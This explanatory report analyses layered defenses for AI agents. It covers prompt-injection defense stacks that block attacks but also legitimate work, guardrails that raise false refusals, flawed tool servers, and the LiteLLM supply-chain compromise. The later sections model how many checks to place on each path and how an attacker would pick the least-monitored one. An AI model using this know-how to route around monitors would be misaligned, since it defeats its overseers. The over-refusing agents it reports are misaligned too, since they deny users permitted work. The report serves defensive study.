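The four-layer stack stopped every attack but completed only 2 of the 40 harmless tasks (5 percent). During the attacks, the agent never called a tool that could change anything, so it was safe mainly because it had stopped working. Without CommandSans, the same stack completed 57.5 percent of tasks, but one attack succeeded.

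If the four defenses had each lost tasks independently, the agent would have completed about 40 percent of tasks with all four in place. It completed 5 percent, and interactions between the defenses account for the difference. Interactions can also raise completion. The agent completed 52.5 percent of tasks with the tool filter alone and 77.5 percent with delimiters added.

The 5 percent figure is partly due to a weakness of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often produced malformed tool calls with the full stack. The smaller stack of delimiters and the tool filter also completed more tasks with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by a much smaller margin. Qwen-Max completed 47.5 percent of tasks with the full stack and 62.5 percent with the smaller one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50.0 and 67.5 percent.

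Across the 13 pairs that combined a text defense with a control on tools, attack success was on average only 0.5 percentage points lower than with the safer defense alone, while task completion was 16 points lower than with the more useful defense alone. Pairs of text defenses did worse, lowering attack success by 0.3 points and task completion by 19.8 points.

### Attackers who know the stack

In tests by Chen and colleagues, the four-layer stack gave up usefulness but resisted a determined attacker no better than the pair of delimiters and tool filter. They used 100 attacks written for each complete stack, and 8.0 percent succeeded against each. Both defenses still helped, since the attacks written for the four-layer stack succeeded 14 percent of the time against the undefended agent, and those written for the pair succeeded 18 percent of the time.

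Eight percent isn't directly comparable with the four-layer stack's earlier zero. In 39 of the 100 tailored attacks, either the attack succeeded or the agent made a call that could change something. Neither happened in any of the 240 standard attacks, so the tailored attacks may have used tasks on which the agent could still act with the stack in place. In a separate automated search, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose such tasks, and an attacking model got past every stack it tried within five attempts.

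### How defenses break each other's work

Three of the researchers compared the four-layer stack's 38 failed tasks with runs of the same tasks under fewer defenses. One defense alone caused the same failure in six cases, the combination of defenses caused it in 30 (79 percent), and two cases remained unclear. Chen and colleagues then used a range of stacks to trace failures caused by combining defenses to three causes.

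One way an added layer can make an agent system worse is by losing information. In one task, the agent had to send the most active user an exact message that began with "Congrats". A paraphrasing defense, which rewords text to disrupt hidden instructions, changed the word to "Congratulations", so the agent sent the wrong message to the right person. In a related task, the agent had to post to the channel with the most members. It read the membership lists and chose correctly, but the Task Shield defense blocked the message because it had not received the lists and could not verify the choice.

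Defenses can also cause errors when they run in the wrong order. CommandSans ignores text shorter than eight characters. In one task, the agent had to copy the seven-character title "Help me" into a file. When Spotlighting ran first, its markers lengthened the title to 23 characters, so CommandSans processed it, treated "Help" as a command and deleted it. The agent wrote only "me" in the file. When CommandSans ran first, it skipped the title, and the agent copied it correctly.

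Other defenses cause errors because they are applied too broadly. Spotlighting added its marker to a file's identifying number as well as to ordinary prose, so when the agent requested file 3, the tool reported that no such file existed. *Parallax* (2026) describes a similar mistake with a classifier trained to recognize prompt injection in text. The system blocked none of 50 legitimate development actions when the classifier was applied only to suitable types of action, but it blocked 18 when the classifier was applied to every type, mostly because the classifier misclassified ordinary actions as injected instructions.

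### What the repairs recovered

Chen and colleagues repaired the four-layer stack by recording where each piece of cleaned text came from. The agent then completed 35 percent of tasks, up from 5 percent, and still no attack succeeded. It had completed more than twice as many with delimiters and the tool filter.

CommandSans had made attacks on the three-layer stack easier because it deleted the delimiters along with other suspicious text. When Chen and colleagues restored the delimiters after cleaning, attack success fell from 3.3 percent to zero, although task completion rose only from 50.0 to 52.5 percent.

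They also wrote 11 rules based on their experience, such as keeping the user's original request and protecting file identifiers from rewriting. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, used the rules to repair six pairs of defenses that the rules were not based on, and task completion rose from 66.7 to 100 percent. When Codex had only the defenses' source code, completion rose to 85.4 percent, and Codex damaged one pair that had worked perfectly before. The test used only eight harmless tasks per pair, and no attack had succeeded even before the repairs, so the results are evidence about usefulness, not security.

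### More refusals for less protection

Even layers that work well together may give diminishing returns. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) studied two small models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their layered defense marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model review its own answer before releasing it. The attacker had ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests.

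The table compares this defense with the reminder alone and the marking alone. "Return" is how many percentage points attack success falls for each percentage point added to false refusals. The paper gives it only for Qwen, but we can calculate it for Llama from the same results.

| Defense | Qwen: false refusals | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: return | Llama: false refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: return |
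|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 74.3% | – | 8.0% | 47.7% | – |
| Reminder | 10.8% | 60.3% | 11.7 | 22.8% | 16.3% | 2.1 |
| Marking | 12.4% | 56.7% | 6.3 | 13.6% | 31.3% | 2.9 |
| Layered | 19.6% | 45.0% | 2.9 | 25.6% | 11.7% | 2.0 |

On Qwen, the return falls steeply as the defense gets stronger, but on Llama, the layered defense gives almost the same return as the reminder. The reminder's figure of 11.7 on Qwen depends on three extra refusals among 250 harmless prompts, so it could easily have been much higher or lower. The evidence that false refusals double or triple is much stronger, though Bayoumi and colleagues used prompts written to provoke needless refusals, and ordinary users would see fewer.

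The layer that reviews the answer caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, yet it provided most of the layered defense's advantage over marking alone on a fixed set of attacks. Keeping the review and dropping some of the changes to the prompt might reduce false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test such a defense.

To reduce false alarms on harmless requests, an earlier version of the defense ran only on prompts that a classifier considered risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, so they bypassed the defense. These requests accounted for 73 percent of the successful attacks.

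### The same guardrails with different models

A stack that works with one model may not work with another. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear power plant's control room run by five agents, all using the same model. An attack counted as successful if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so no model had to judge the outcome.

Turning on ten layers of guardrails reduced attack success from 27.1 to 20.2 percent with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 36.4 to 38.5 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect of one agent, a safety advisor, differed even more between the two models. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the advisor reduced attack success from 20.8 to 1.4 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it from 33.3 to 43.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Lee and colleagues, the advisor running on Claude approved many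 requests from attackers posing as authorities, while the one on GPT vetoed the same requests.

The evidence that the defenses harmed Claude is weak. The rise of 2.1 points could easily be chance, and the advisor's rise of 9.8 points is only about seven of 72 sessions. The attacker also generated new messages for each model, so luck in the attacks may explain part of the difference. The advisor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 15 to one, which is harder to attribute to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that a layer can help one model and not another.

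*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports another case, involving malicious instructions in tool descriptions. A filter reduced attack success against GPT-4o but increased it against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper suggests that the filter's own instructions may have interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse.

### When the last layer is a person

False alarms can also make a human reviewer less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but according to the site Hyrax, people in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent, and its rate did not fall as the session went on.

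In the office assistant, a new filter that refers every doubtful message to the owner could therefore make the owner's approval less reliable. The strength of the reviewers in Anthropic's study fell from about 0.19 to 0.05, in the units used for the budget calculations. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also overload automated checks. In a system such as Kairos, where Hempel and colleagues count a failed check as a refusal, this would also stop legitimate work.

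### Layers that cost little

Some layers interfere very little with ordinary work. Bhowmik stacked four memory defenses and found no measurable loss of accuracy, though the agent processed 4.5 percent more text. But two of the defenses never blocked anything, and another blocked only three conversation turns in each round of tests, so the stack had few chances to interfere. The stack also needed a repair before testing, because wrapping the defenses around each other had cut the memory filter off from the stored memories. Bhowmik noticed the problem because the system crashed, and warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

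In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail corrected 30 of 151 scenarios that an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. The position of a check can matter as much as its design. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that act in physical surroundings. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of safe tasks when it checked the perception stage and on 18.4 percent when it checked the agent's detailed plan, probably because verbs in a plan look riskier out of context. The agent completed 61.9 percent of safe tasks without a guardrail and 59.2 percent with the check at the perception stage.

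### From 31.2 to 4.2 percent

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) has the strongest reported gain from combining defenses. Paul and Nandy attacked a pipeline of six agents that analyzed financial documents, using 14 kinds of injection with 50 attempts each. Four defenses together reduced the attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. The defenses were signing messages between agents, filtering each agent's inputs and outputs, limiting each agent to the tools its role requires, and looking for unusual patterns of communication.

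| Route of attack | Without the four defenses | Most effective single defense | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4%, filter | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 9.5%, filter | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8%, signatures | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5%, pattern detector | 3.4% |

The combination beat the best single defense on every route. The overall result may be slightly better than Paul and Nandy report, because the figures for the four routes average 3.2 percent, not the reported 4.2. But signatures had no effect on attacks through user input or tool outputs, and the filter had none on messages between agents, so much of the overall gain came from covering different routes rather than adding layers to the same one. The result is therefore compatible with *DefenseComposer*, whose defenses all acted on the same sequence of text and tool calls.

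The gain might not be as large in practice. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of attacks and models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is also unclear why signatures worked so well against poisoned messages from a compromised agent, since that agent could presumably sign its own messages.

The paper's largest omission is that it doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the pipeline still completes with the defenses in place. Paul and Nandy do report that the defenses add 225 milliseconds to a task. The classifier in their filter has a false alarm rate of 2.3 percent, and a typical task involves 15 messages between agents. If that rate applies to each message independently, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in about 30 percent of legitimate tasks. The four-layer stack that completed 2 of 40 tasks would look better than theirs if attack success were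 the only measure.

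## Who protects components that belong to different companies?

An operator can add layers around an agent, but other companies usually supply many of the components inside. The model comes from one company, the tools from several more, and the connecting code often from open-source maintainers, some of them unpaid. Each supplier decides how much to spend on security, while much of the loss from a failure falls on someone else, which is the situation the economic models were built to analyze.

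### A tool maker with little to lose

Suppose the office company installs a free document converter from a small outside firm. The converter can read the client list, so a flaw in either the tool or the office's own setup is enough to lose the list. A working system is worth 10 to the office but only 2 to the tool maker, which would be embarrassed by a failure but lose no clients. A unit of effort costs the office 2 but costs the tool maker only 1, because it knows its own code. As before, reliability at combined effort x is 1 − e^(−x).

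Under the weakest-link rule, the tool maker stops at a failure probability of 1/2, so reliability is at most 0.50. The office would have been willing to raise it to 0.80. The best joint outcome is a reliability of 0.75, where one more unit of effort from both companies costs them 3 in total and gains them 3. The tool maker has the lower cost of effort, but its small stake makes it the weakest link. If its stake were below 1, even the first unit of effort would cost it more than it gained, and it would make no effort.

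The office may also be able to contain the tool from outside, for example with a monitor on system calls. Both efforts then protect the same path, so total effort is the better model. In that case, the office does all the work and reliability is 0.80. At the optimum, the tool maker would do all the work because its effort costs half as much, and reliability would be 0.92.

### Making the cheaper party pay

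For total effort, Varian proposes a fine on the party with the lowest cost of prevention, equal to the losses that a failure causes the others. The tool maker's payoff becomes

2 · P(x) − 10 · (1 − P(x)) − x

A little more effort now brings the tool maker (2 + 10) · P′(x), which is the benefit to both companies, and still costs 1. It therefore continues until the probability of failure is 1/12, as a single owner would. (Varian's printed formula adds the fine instead of subtracting it, but the condition that follows is correct.)

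The tool maker could also pay the fine to the office as compensation. Under this rule, called strict liability, the tool maker pays after any failure, even if it was careful. The office then gets 10 whether or not the system works, so it spends nothing on security. This does no harm under total effort, because the office should spend nothing anyway.

The model leaves out the tool maker's option to withdraw the converter. Even at its best level of effort, the fined tool maker has a payoff of about −1.5, so it would do better to stop offering the converter unless the office paid for it.

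### Why the weakest link needs a standard of care

Under the weakest-link rule, full compensation removes effort that the system needs. The office again makes no effort, so the lower of the two efforts is zero and the system always fails. The tool maker can't prevent this, so it makes no effort either.

Varian's alternative is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a company pays for the other's loss only if it fell short. Suppose the standard is the best joint level, 1.39 units, and the office meets it. While the tool maker is below the standard, another unit of effort is worth more than 3 to it, because the effort reduces both its own loss and the damages it would owe. Each unit costs 1, so the tool maker adds effort until it reaches the standard. It stops there because effort beyond the office's level is wasted. The same reasoning applies to the office, whose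 effort costs 2 per unit.

When both companies meet the standard, neither pays the other, so the office bears its own loss and still has a reason to do its share.

| Rule | Reliability with no liability | With strict liability on the tool maker | With due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Weakest link | At most 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Due care works under both rules, but each needs a different standard. Under total effort, the court should require 2.48 units from the tool maker and none from the office. To set either standard, the court has to know what prevention costs each company and how their efforts combine.

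### Who should go first

The order of moves in the software market usually matches Varian's advice for total effort, which is to let the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first. The tool maker, whose ratio is 2 compared with the office's 5, publishes a tool, and the office then decides how closely to guard it.

An operator can reverse the order by committing in advance, for example by installing every update automatically without checking it. If the tool maker knows this and responds, it supplies 0.69 units, and reliability falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The office still prefers this, because its payoff is 5, compared with 4.78 when it does the work itself. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability is 0.50 in either order.

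In practice, an operator can see that a tool exists, but seldom how carefully its maker tested it.

### Insuring instead of protecting

A company can also reduce what a failure would cost it. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), call this self-insurance, and their main example is keeping backups. In their model, a player's expected payoff is

M − p · L · (1 − s) · (1 − H) − b · e − c · s

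M is the player's starting wealth, p is the probability of an attack and L is the loss. The player chooses a protection level e and a self-insurance level s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. H is the joint protection level, which under weakest link is the lowest e of any player.

Suppose the expected loss p · L is $10,000, full protection costs $2,000 and full self-insurance costs $4,000. If everyone protects at level e, each player's total cost is $10,000 − $8,000 · e. This is less than the cost of self-insurance only if e is above 0.75. Below that level, every player prefers to self-insure and stop protecting.

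Large groups are therefore fragile. If each of 50 suppliers has a 1 percent chance of neglecting security completely, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that a slight rumor of one defection can make the whole group give up on protection.

Differences between players make this worse. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), a companion paper by the same three researchers, shows that a single player who can insure more cheaply than it can protect prevents full protection. A free tool's maker may well be such a player, because a license that disclaims liability limits its losses at almost no cost. For agent tools, the model predicts that operators will rely on backups and short-lived passwords instead of pressing suppliers to fix their code, although backups would not help with a leaked client list.

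### Attackers who want any victim

A thief who wants a particular client list will look for the weakest path to it, while someone who wants any computer to send spam from will look for the easiest target and leave the rest alone. Grossklags and colleagues call the second case the weakest-target game. In its harsher version, the attack on the least protected player always succeeds.

Each player then wants to be slightly better protected than the worst one, and no fixed set of choices is stable. Players randomize instead. With N players, each relies on full self-insurance with probability

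1 − (c / (p · L))^(1/(N − 1))

If self-insurance costs 40 percent of the expected loss and protection costs more than that, the probability that a given player self-insures is 60 percent with two players, 10 percent with ten and 2 percent with fifty. In a large market, nearly everyone gambles on not being the least protected. Together they spend more than a central planner would. The planner would insure one target, ideally a decoy system, and have the others protect themselves just enough to be less attractive to attackers.

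In the milder version, protection can also stop an attack on the weakest player. Full protection by everyone is then stable if and only if protection costs no player more than self-insurance does.

The game fits attackers who scan the internet for any badly guarded tool server. It predicts that operators will compare their security with that of other operators and spend money to stay ahead. But the others are safe only if the attacker stops after attacking the weakest operator, which is unlikely when many companies run the same component.

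### How many shared tools have flaws?

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, and found 106 previously unknown flaws. It confirmed each one by getting an agent to trigger it. By the time of the paper, 67 had received numbers in the public CVE catalog of security flaws. One was in a computer-use agent with 11,000 stars on GitHub.

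That is about one confirmed flaw per 376 repositories. This is a minimum, because the scan covered only three types of flaw in servers written in two families of programming language, and it left out login and configuration errors.

Servers in actual use look worse. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found 640 live servers on the public internet in July 2026, tested 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities. It found that 91.8 percent of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common system for controlling access. Some of these may offer only public information and need no login, but the paper also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. The protocol could require a minimum level of security, but its specification makes OAuth optional.

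In one comparison, 41.6 percent of the servers had disappeared three days later. Liability has little effect on a supplier that may be gone before anyone discovers the damage.

The figures for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, are higher but less certain. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that one analysis found security vulnerabilities in 26.1 percent of 31,132 skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) explains that the data came from December 2025, when skills had existed for about two months. Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but *Context Matters* notes that a high rate of warnings may mean many malicious skills or many false alarms.

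These counts don't prove that suppliers free ride, since inexperience would also produce flaws. Suppliers' responses to reports are more informative. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 known flaws in 45 servers. Maintainers treated 33 as high priority and ignored only 3, so most did more than the zero effort that the model predicts for a supplier with a very small stake. Even so, completed repairs took 37 days on average, and 4 of the 41 repairs examined left the flaw exploitable.

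Shi and colleagues also tested a defense that needs no help from the tool maker. They added warnings to the tools' descriptions and had the model reconsider each call, which cut attack success from 56.6 to 0.04 percent. Having the model reconsider calls, without the warnings, cut it to 2.2 percent. The test used GPT-4o and a fixed set of attacks, and the paper gives no false alarm rate. If the result holds up, operators can make up for some careless suppliers, so security against these flaws depends less on the weakest link and more on total effort.

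Operators can do less about flaws in the software that tools are built on. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 24 validated MCP vulnerabilities, including some in development kits, which many tool makers use.

### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. On October 21, 2026, its release system published a version containing software that stole passwords and access keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account.

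In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's code.

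LiteLLM's releases had several layers of protection that looked separate, but the owner's account controlled all of them. Restrictions on one repository blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release process, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

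The malicious package stayed on Python's main software index for nearly two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often download a package repeatedly. Less than five hours after the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. By late October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

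An earlier compromise, in March, began one supplier further back. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security that LiteLLM had added to its pipeline as a check. LiteLLM's build system installed the bad version automatically, which let the attackers in, and malicious code ended up in two LiteLLM releases. The figure in the title is the security company CloudSEK's estimate of how many organizations were exposed, and nobody has verified it.

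Revoking a key takes minutes, but much of the damage in October could have harmed LiteLLM's users rather than the company itself. A court applying a standard of due care would easily find LiteLLM negligent, because it knew of the danger and the precaution took so little effort. But LiteLLM had worked on its release controls, so the failure looks more like an oversight than a decision to free ride. Liability can give a company a stronger reason to check for oversights, but it can't prevent all of them.

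### Does European law set a standard of care?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, including software. According to DataGuidance, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, have a policy for handling reports of flaws, and take corrective action. Article 13 also requires "due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties" (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). According to The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026), most attention has gone to the Act's final deadline in December 2027.

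One part, which has applied since September 11, 2026, requires manufacturers to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting. Under the timetable in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), they must send a warning within 24 hours, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. Organizations that support open-source projects must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

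The reporting duty is precise, but it isn't a standard of care in Varian's sense, because it begins only once an attack is under way and a careless supplier can meet it just as easily as a careful one. It may still help operators limit the damage, and it makes failures harder to hide.

The duty of due diligence comes closer, because it applies before anything goes wrong and makes the company that assembles a product responsible for its choice of parts. However, a supplier can't tell from the phrase "due diligence" how much effort is enough. In the model, the tool maker meets the standard because it knows exactly what the standard is. Until regulators or courts define the standard for agent tools, cautious suppliers may do too much and others too little. The wording could also miss cases like the one in March, because LiteLLM ran Trivy while building its product, and it isn't clear that this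 made Trivy a component.

Many manufacturers may not be able to comply yet. Doc McConnell of Finite State, a company that sells compliance services, told The IT Nerd that many lack accurate lists of the software in their products. Without an accurate list, a manufacturer may miss some of the suppliers it has to examine.

### What about small suppliers?

A uniform minimum would burden small suppliers most. In the sample that Shi and colleagues studied, the average repair changed about 204 lines of code in three or four files. That is routine work for a company with a security team, but it may take a volunteer several evenings. Volunteers with the same duties as large companies may stop publishing.

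In the office example, suppose the tool maker's cost doubles to 2 per unit. The best joint level of effort falls from 1.39 to 1.10, so a standard of 1.39 is now too strict. Keeping it lowers the companies' joint payoff only from 3.61 to 3.45. But the tool maker's payoff is −1.27 at the old standard and still −0.86 at the ideal one, so it would rather withdraw in both cases. A lower standard for small firms would therefore not be enough. Someone else has to pay part of the tool maker's cost, and the office can afford to because it gains more than 4 from a protected tool.

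*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies when companies will share such costs. In its model, a company can guard itself against each risky partner or join others in removing the risk at its source. For example, suppose ten offices use the converter, and each would spend $2,000 to contain it, or $20,000 in total. If repairing the converter costs $5,000, they could each pay $500 instead.

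Whether the arrangement lasts depends on what outsiders can see. If costs and security work are private, an office that refuses to contribute can't tell whether the tool is safe and has to spend the $2,000 anyway, so all ten have a reason to join. If they are public, an office can watch the other nine pay for the repair and then use the safe tool without contributing. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan show that cooperation can then break down. Publishing security audits would help operators decide how much protection to add, but could also make it harder to find anyone to pay for the repairs.

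A marketplace could avoid this by charging every operator a small fee and spending the money on the tools they share. Separate contracts are harder to arrange because companies usually deal only with their direct suppliers. LiteLLM's users could have offered to pay for better security at LiteLLM, but the March attack started at Aqua Security, and few of them would have had a reason to think about Aqua's scanner.

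## With a fixed budget, do uniform checks beat layered defense?

Suppose an office cannot get its suppliers to do more and can afford eight checks of its own for the assistant's four paths to the client list. It could put the same two checks on every path, or layer more checks on the busiest path and leave fewer for the others. We can use the error rates Yang measured for pattern rules and model judges to calculate which plan stops more attacks.

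### Eight checks on four paths

Plan A puts the rules and one judge, Claude Opus, on every path. Plan B puts the rules and three judges, including GPT-5.5, on the email path. It puts two checks on the web path and one check on each remaining path.

| Path | Plan A | Missed | Plan B | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Rules and Opus | 1.25% | Rules and three judges | 0.36% |
| Web page | Rules and Opus | 1.25% | Rules and Opus | 1.25% |
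| Subagent report | Rules and Opus | 1.25% | Opus | 10.5% |
| Script | Rules and Opus | 1.25% | Rules | 13.4% |

The rates come from 560 harmful actions. Of these, 7 got past both the rules and Opus, and 2 got past all four checks on plan B's email path.

An attacker who knows the defenses succeeds 1.25 percent of the time against plan A. The same attacker succeeds 13.4 percent of the time against plan B by using a script, nearly eleven times as often. If tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 12 percent against plan A and 76 percent against plan B.

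With these two kinds of check, no other way of dividing the eight checks can beat plan A. Any plan that gives one path more than two checks leaves another with fewer than two, and the rules and Opus each miss at least 10.5 percent when used alone.

### Inputs that arrive at random

Accidents don't seek out the weakest path. Suppose a share m of harmful inputs arrives by email and the rest divide evenly among the other three paths. Out of every 560 harmful inputs, plan B misses

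2m + 47(1 − m)

where 47 is the average of 7, 59 and 75, the misses on the other three paths. Plan A always misses 7. Plan B is therefore better only when m exceeds 40/45, or about 89 percent. If its three judges were all Claude models, the email path would miss 4 instead of 2, and the threshold would rise to 93 percent.

The threshold also depends on how the inputs that don't arrive by email are divided among the other paths. In the earlier accident example, 70 percent arrived by email, 20 percent through web pages, 9 percent through reports and 1 percent through scripts. Plan B would miss 1.58 percent of these, so plan A still misses fewer. If email's share grew while the other three kept the same proportions, plan B would become the better plan at 78 percent, because most of the remaining inputs would use the well-guarded web path.

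If 95 percent of accidents arrive by email and the rest are split evenly among the other paths, plan B misses only 0.76 percent of all accidents. But plan A becomes better again once about 4 percent of harmful inputs come from attackers who choose the script path.

Plan B also uses more compute in the conditions that favor it. If ordinary traffic follows the same pattern, with 89 percent arriving by email, plan B makes about 2.7 judge calls per input, compared with one for plan A.

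*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for concentrating defenses. The researchers simulated pipelines that handled refunds and other customer requests, and replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false information. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59 percent of successful attacks. They then ranked the channels without using attack data, by combining each channel's position in the network with the loss of accuracy when they removed the channel or emptied its messages. Monitoring the top-ranked fifth prevented 32.2 percent of attacks, compared with 14.0 percent for a random fifth.

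This resembles the case of random inputs, because the main experiments attacked every channel in turn. An attacker could use the same ranking to choose targets. With two points of entry, attacks on the top-ranked channels succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for random channels. An attacker who learned which fifth of the channels had monitors could choose from the other four fifths. Random placement is also a weaker baseline than the cheaper check on every channel that plan A would suggest.

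### What the numbers assume

The comparison assumes that Yang's rates hold on all four paths and that no attacker adapts to the checks. It also relies on only 7 joint misses out of 560, for which the 95 percent interval is about 0.5 to 2.6 percent. Even at 2.6 percent, plan A would be five times better against an attacker who chooses the path. The 89 percent threshold is less certain and could be anywhere from 74 to 98 percent over the same interval.

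Plan A handles unfamiliar actions better. Of the 87 mostly cloud-related actions on which the rules did badly, the rules and Opus together missed only 1. If the office's scripts did this kind of work, plan B's script path would let through about half of all attacks.

Neither plan is adequate if the scripts resemble the dangerous shell commands in another team's collection. The rules failed to block 431 of those 558 commands, and individual judges failed to block between 336 and 407. The overlap Yang reports implies that the rules and the best judge together would miss slightly more than half. The attacker would then choose the script path under either plan, so the owner should buy a sandbox before paying for another check that reads text.

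An attacker who rewords actions to avoid the rules does more damage to plan B, because its script path then has no working check, while plan A still has Opus on every path.

### An undiscovered shortcut

Let q be the probability that the assistant also has an unguarded path its owner doesn't know about and that the attacker finds it. If the weakest known path has miss rate p, the attacker succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)p.

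| Chance of a shortcut | Success against plan A | Success against plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 17.7% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 22.1% |

Plan A is always better, but its advantage shrinks from nearly elevenfold to twofold. Once q exceeds about 1.2 percent, the shortcut contributes more to plan A's risk than the known paths do. When q is 5 percent, even perfect checks on all four known paths would only reduce the risk from 6.2 to 5 percent. Halving the chance of a shortcut would reduce it to 3.7 percent, so the owner should look for missing paths before adding layers.

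### Two judges instead of a mixed pair

Much of plan A's lead comes from pairing rules with a judge. When Claude Haiku and Opus were the two judges, 29 actions, or 5.2 percent, got past both. If both plans used that pair wherever they now use the rules and Opus, plan A would be only 2.6 times better against an attacker who chooses the path, and plan B would do better on random inputs once email's share exceeded 48 percent. Spreading checks evenly helps much less if the checks on each path tend to miss the same actions.

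### Unequal losses

The paths may also differ in how much damage an attack can do. In the earlier example, a successful attack cost $20,000 through an email or web page, $10,000 through a report and $80,000 through a script. Under plan A, the attacker's best choice is the script, where each attempt causes an expected loss of $1,000.

The owner could move plan B's four-layer defense to the script, put the rules and Opus on email, and leave Opus on the web path and the rules on the report path. This reduces the expected loss through the script to $286, but the expected loss through the web path is now about $2,100. Plan A is still better, even though the four-layer defense now protects the most valuable target.

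A smaller shift, moving one check from the report path to the script path, does almost as well as plan A. The largest expected loss is then $1,054, on the report path. If a successful attack through a report cost only $5,000, the largest expected loss would fall to $527, and this uneven plan would be nearly twice as good as plan A. Opus alone misses about eight times as many attacks as the mixed pair, so it is enough on a path where a successful attack costs less than about an eighth as much as on the costliest path.

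A thief who wants only the client list would value all four paths equally, so plan A would again be the right choice. The security games in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* can represent such an attacker because they give each target separate payoffs for defender and attacker.

### Putting every layer on a shared gate

The owner has to choose between plans A and B because a check on one path does nothing for the other three. If all four paths crossed one gate, each layer added there would cover every path, so the owner would not have to choose between covering every path and adding layers. With the rules and three judges at the gate, the owner would use four checks instead of eight and miss 0.36 percent of attacks on every path. That is as good as plan B on email and 3.5 times better than plan A against an attacker who chooses the path.

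The owner might not need three judges. In Yang's data, the rules and GPT-5.5 together missed the same number of actions, 2 of 560, assuming a person correctly handles everything GPT-5.5 refers for review.

A gate requires fewer checks to install and maintain, but it may not be cheaper to run. With four layers, every action triggers four checks, compared with two under plan A. The gate's false alarms also affect all the work. Opus raised false alarms on 16 of Yang's 379 harmless actions. Opus, Haiku and Sonnet together would have raised them on between 18 and 38, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

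If the owner needs two gates to cover everything, the budget still allows four layers at each gate. The full conflict between plans A and B returns only when the four paths share no useful point.

### When no shared gate is possible

Kairos and AgentBouncer come close to providing a shared gate for an agent on one computer. In many pipelines, though, it is hard to judge what an action means at the point where all paths meet.

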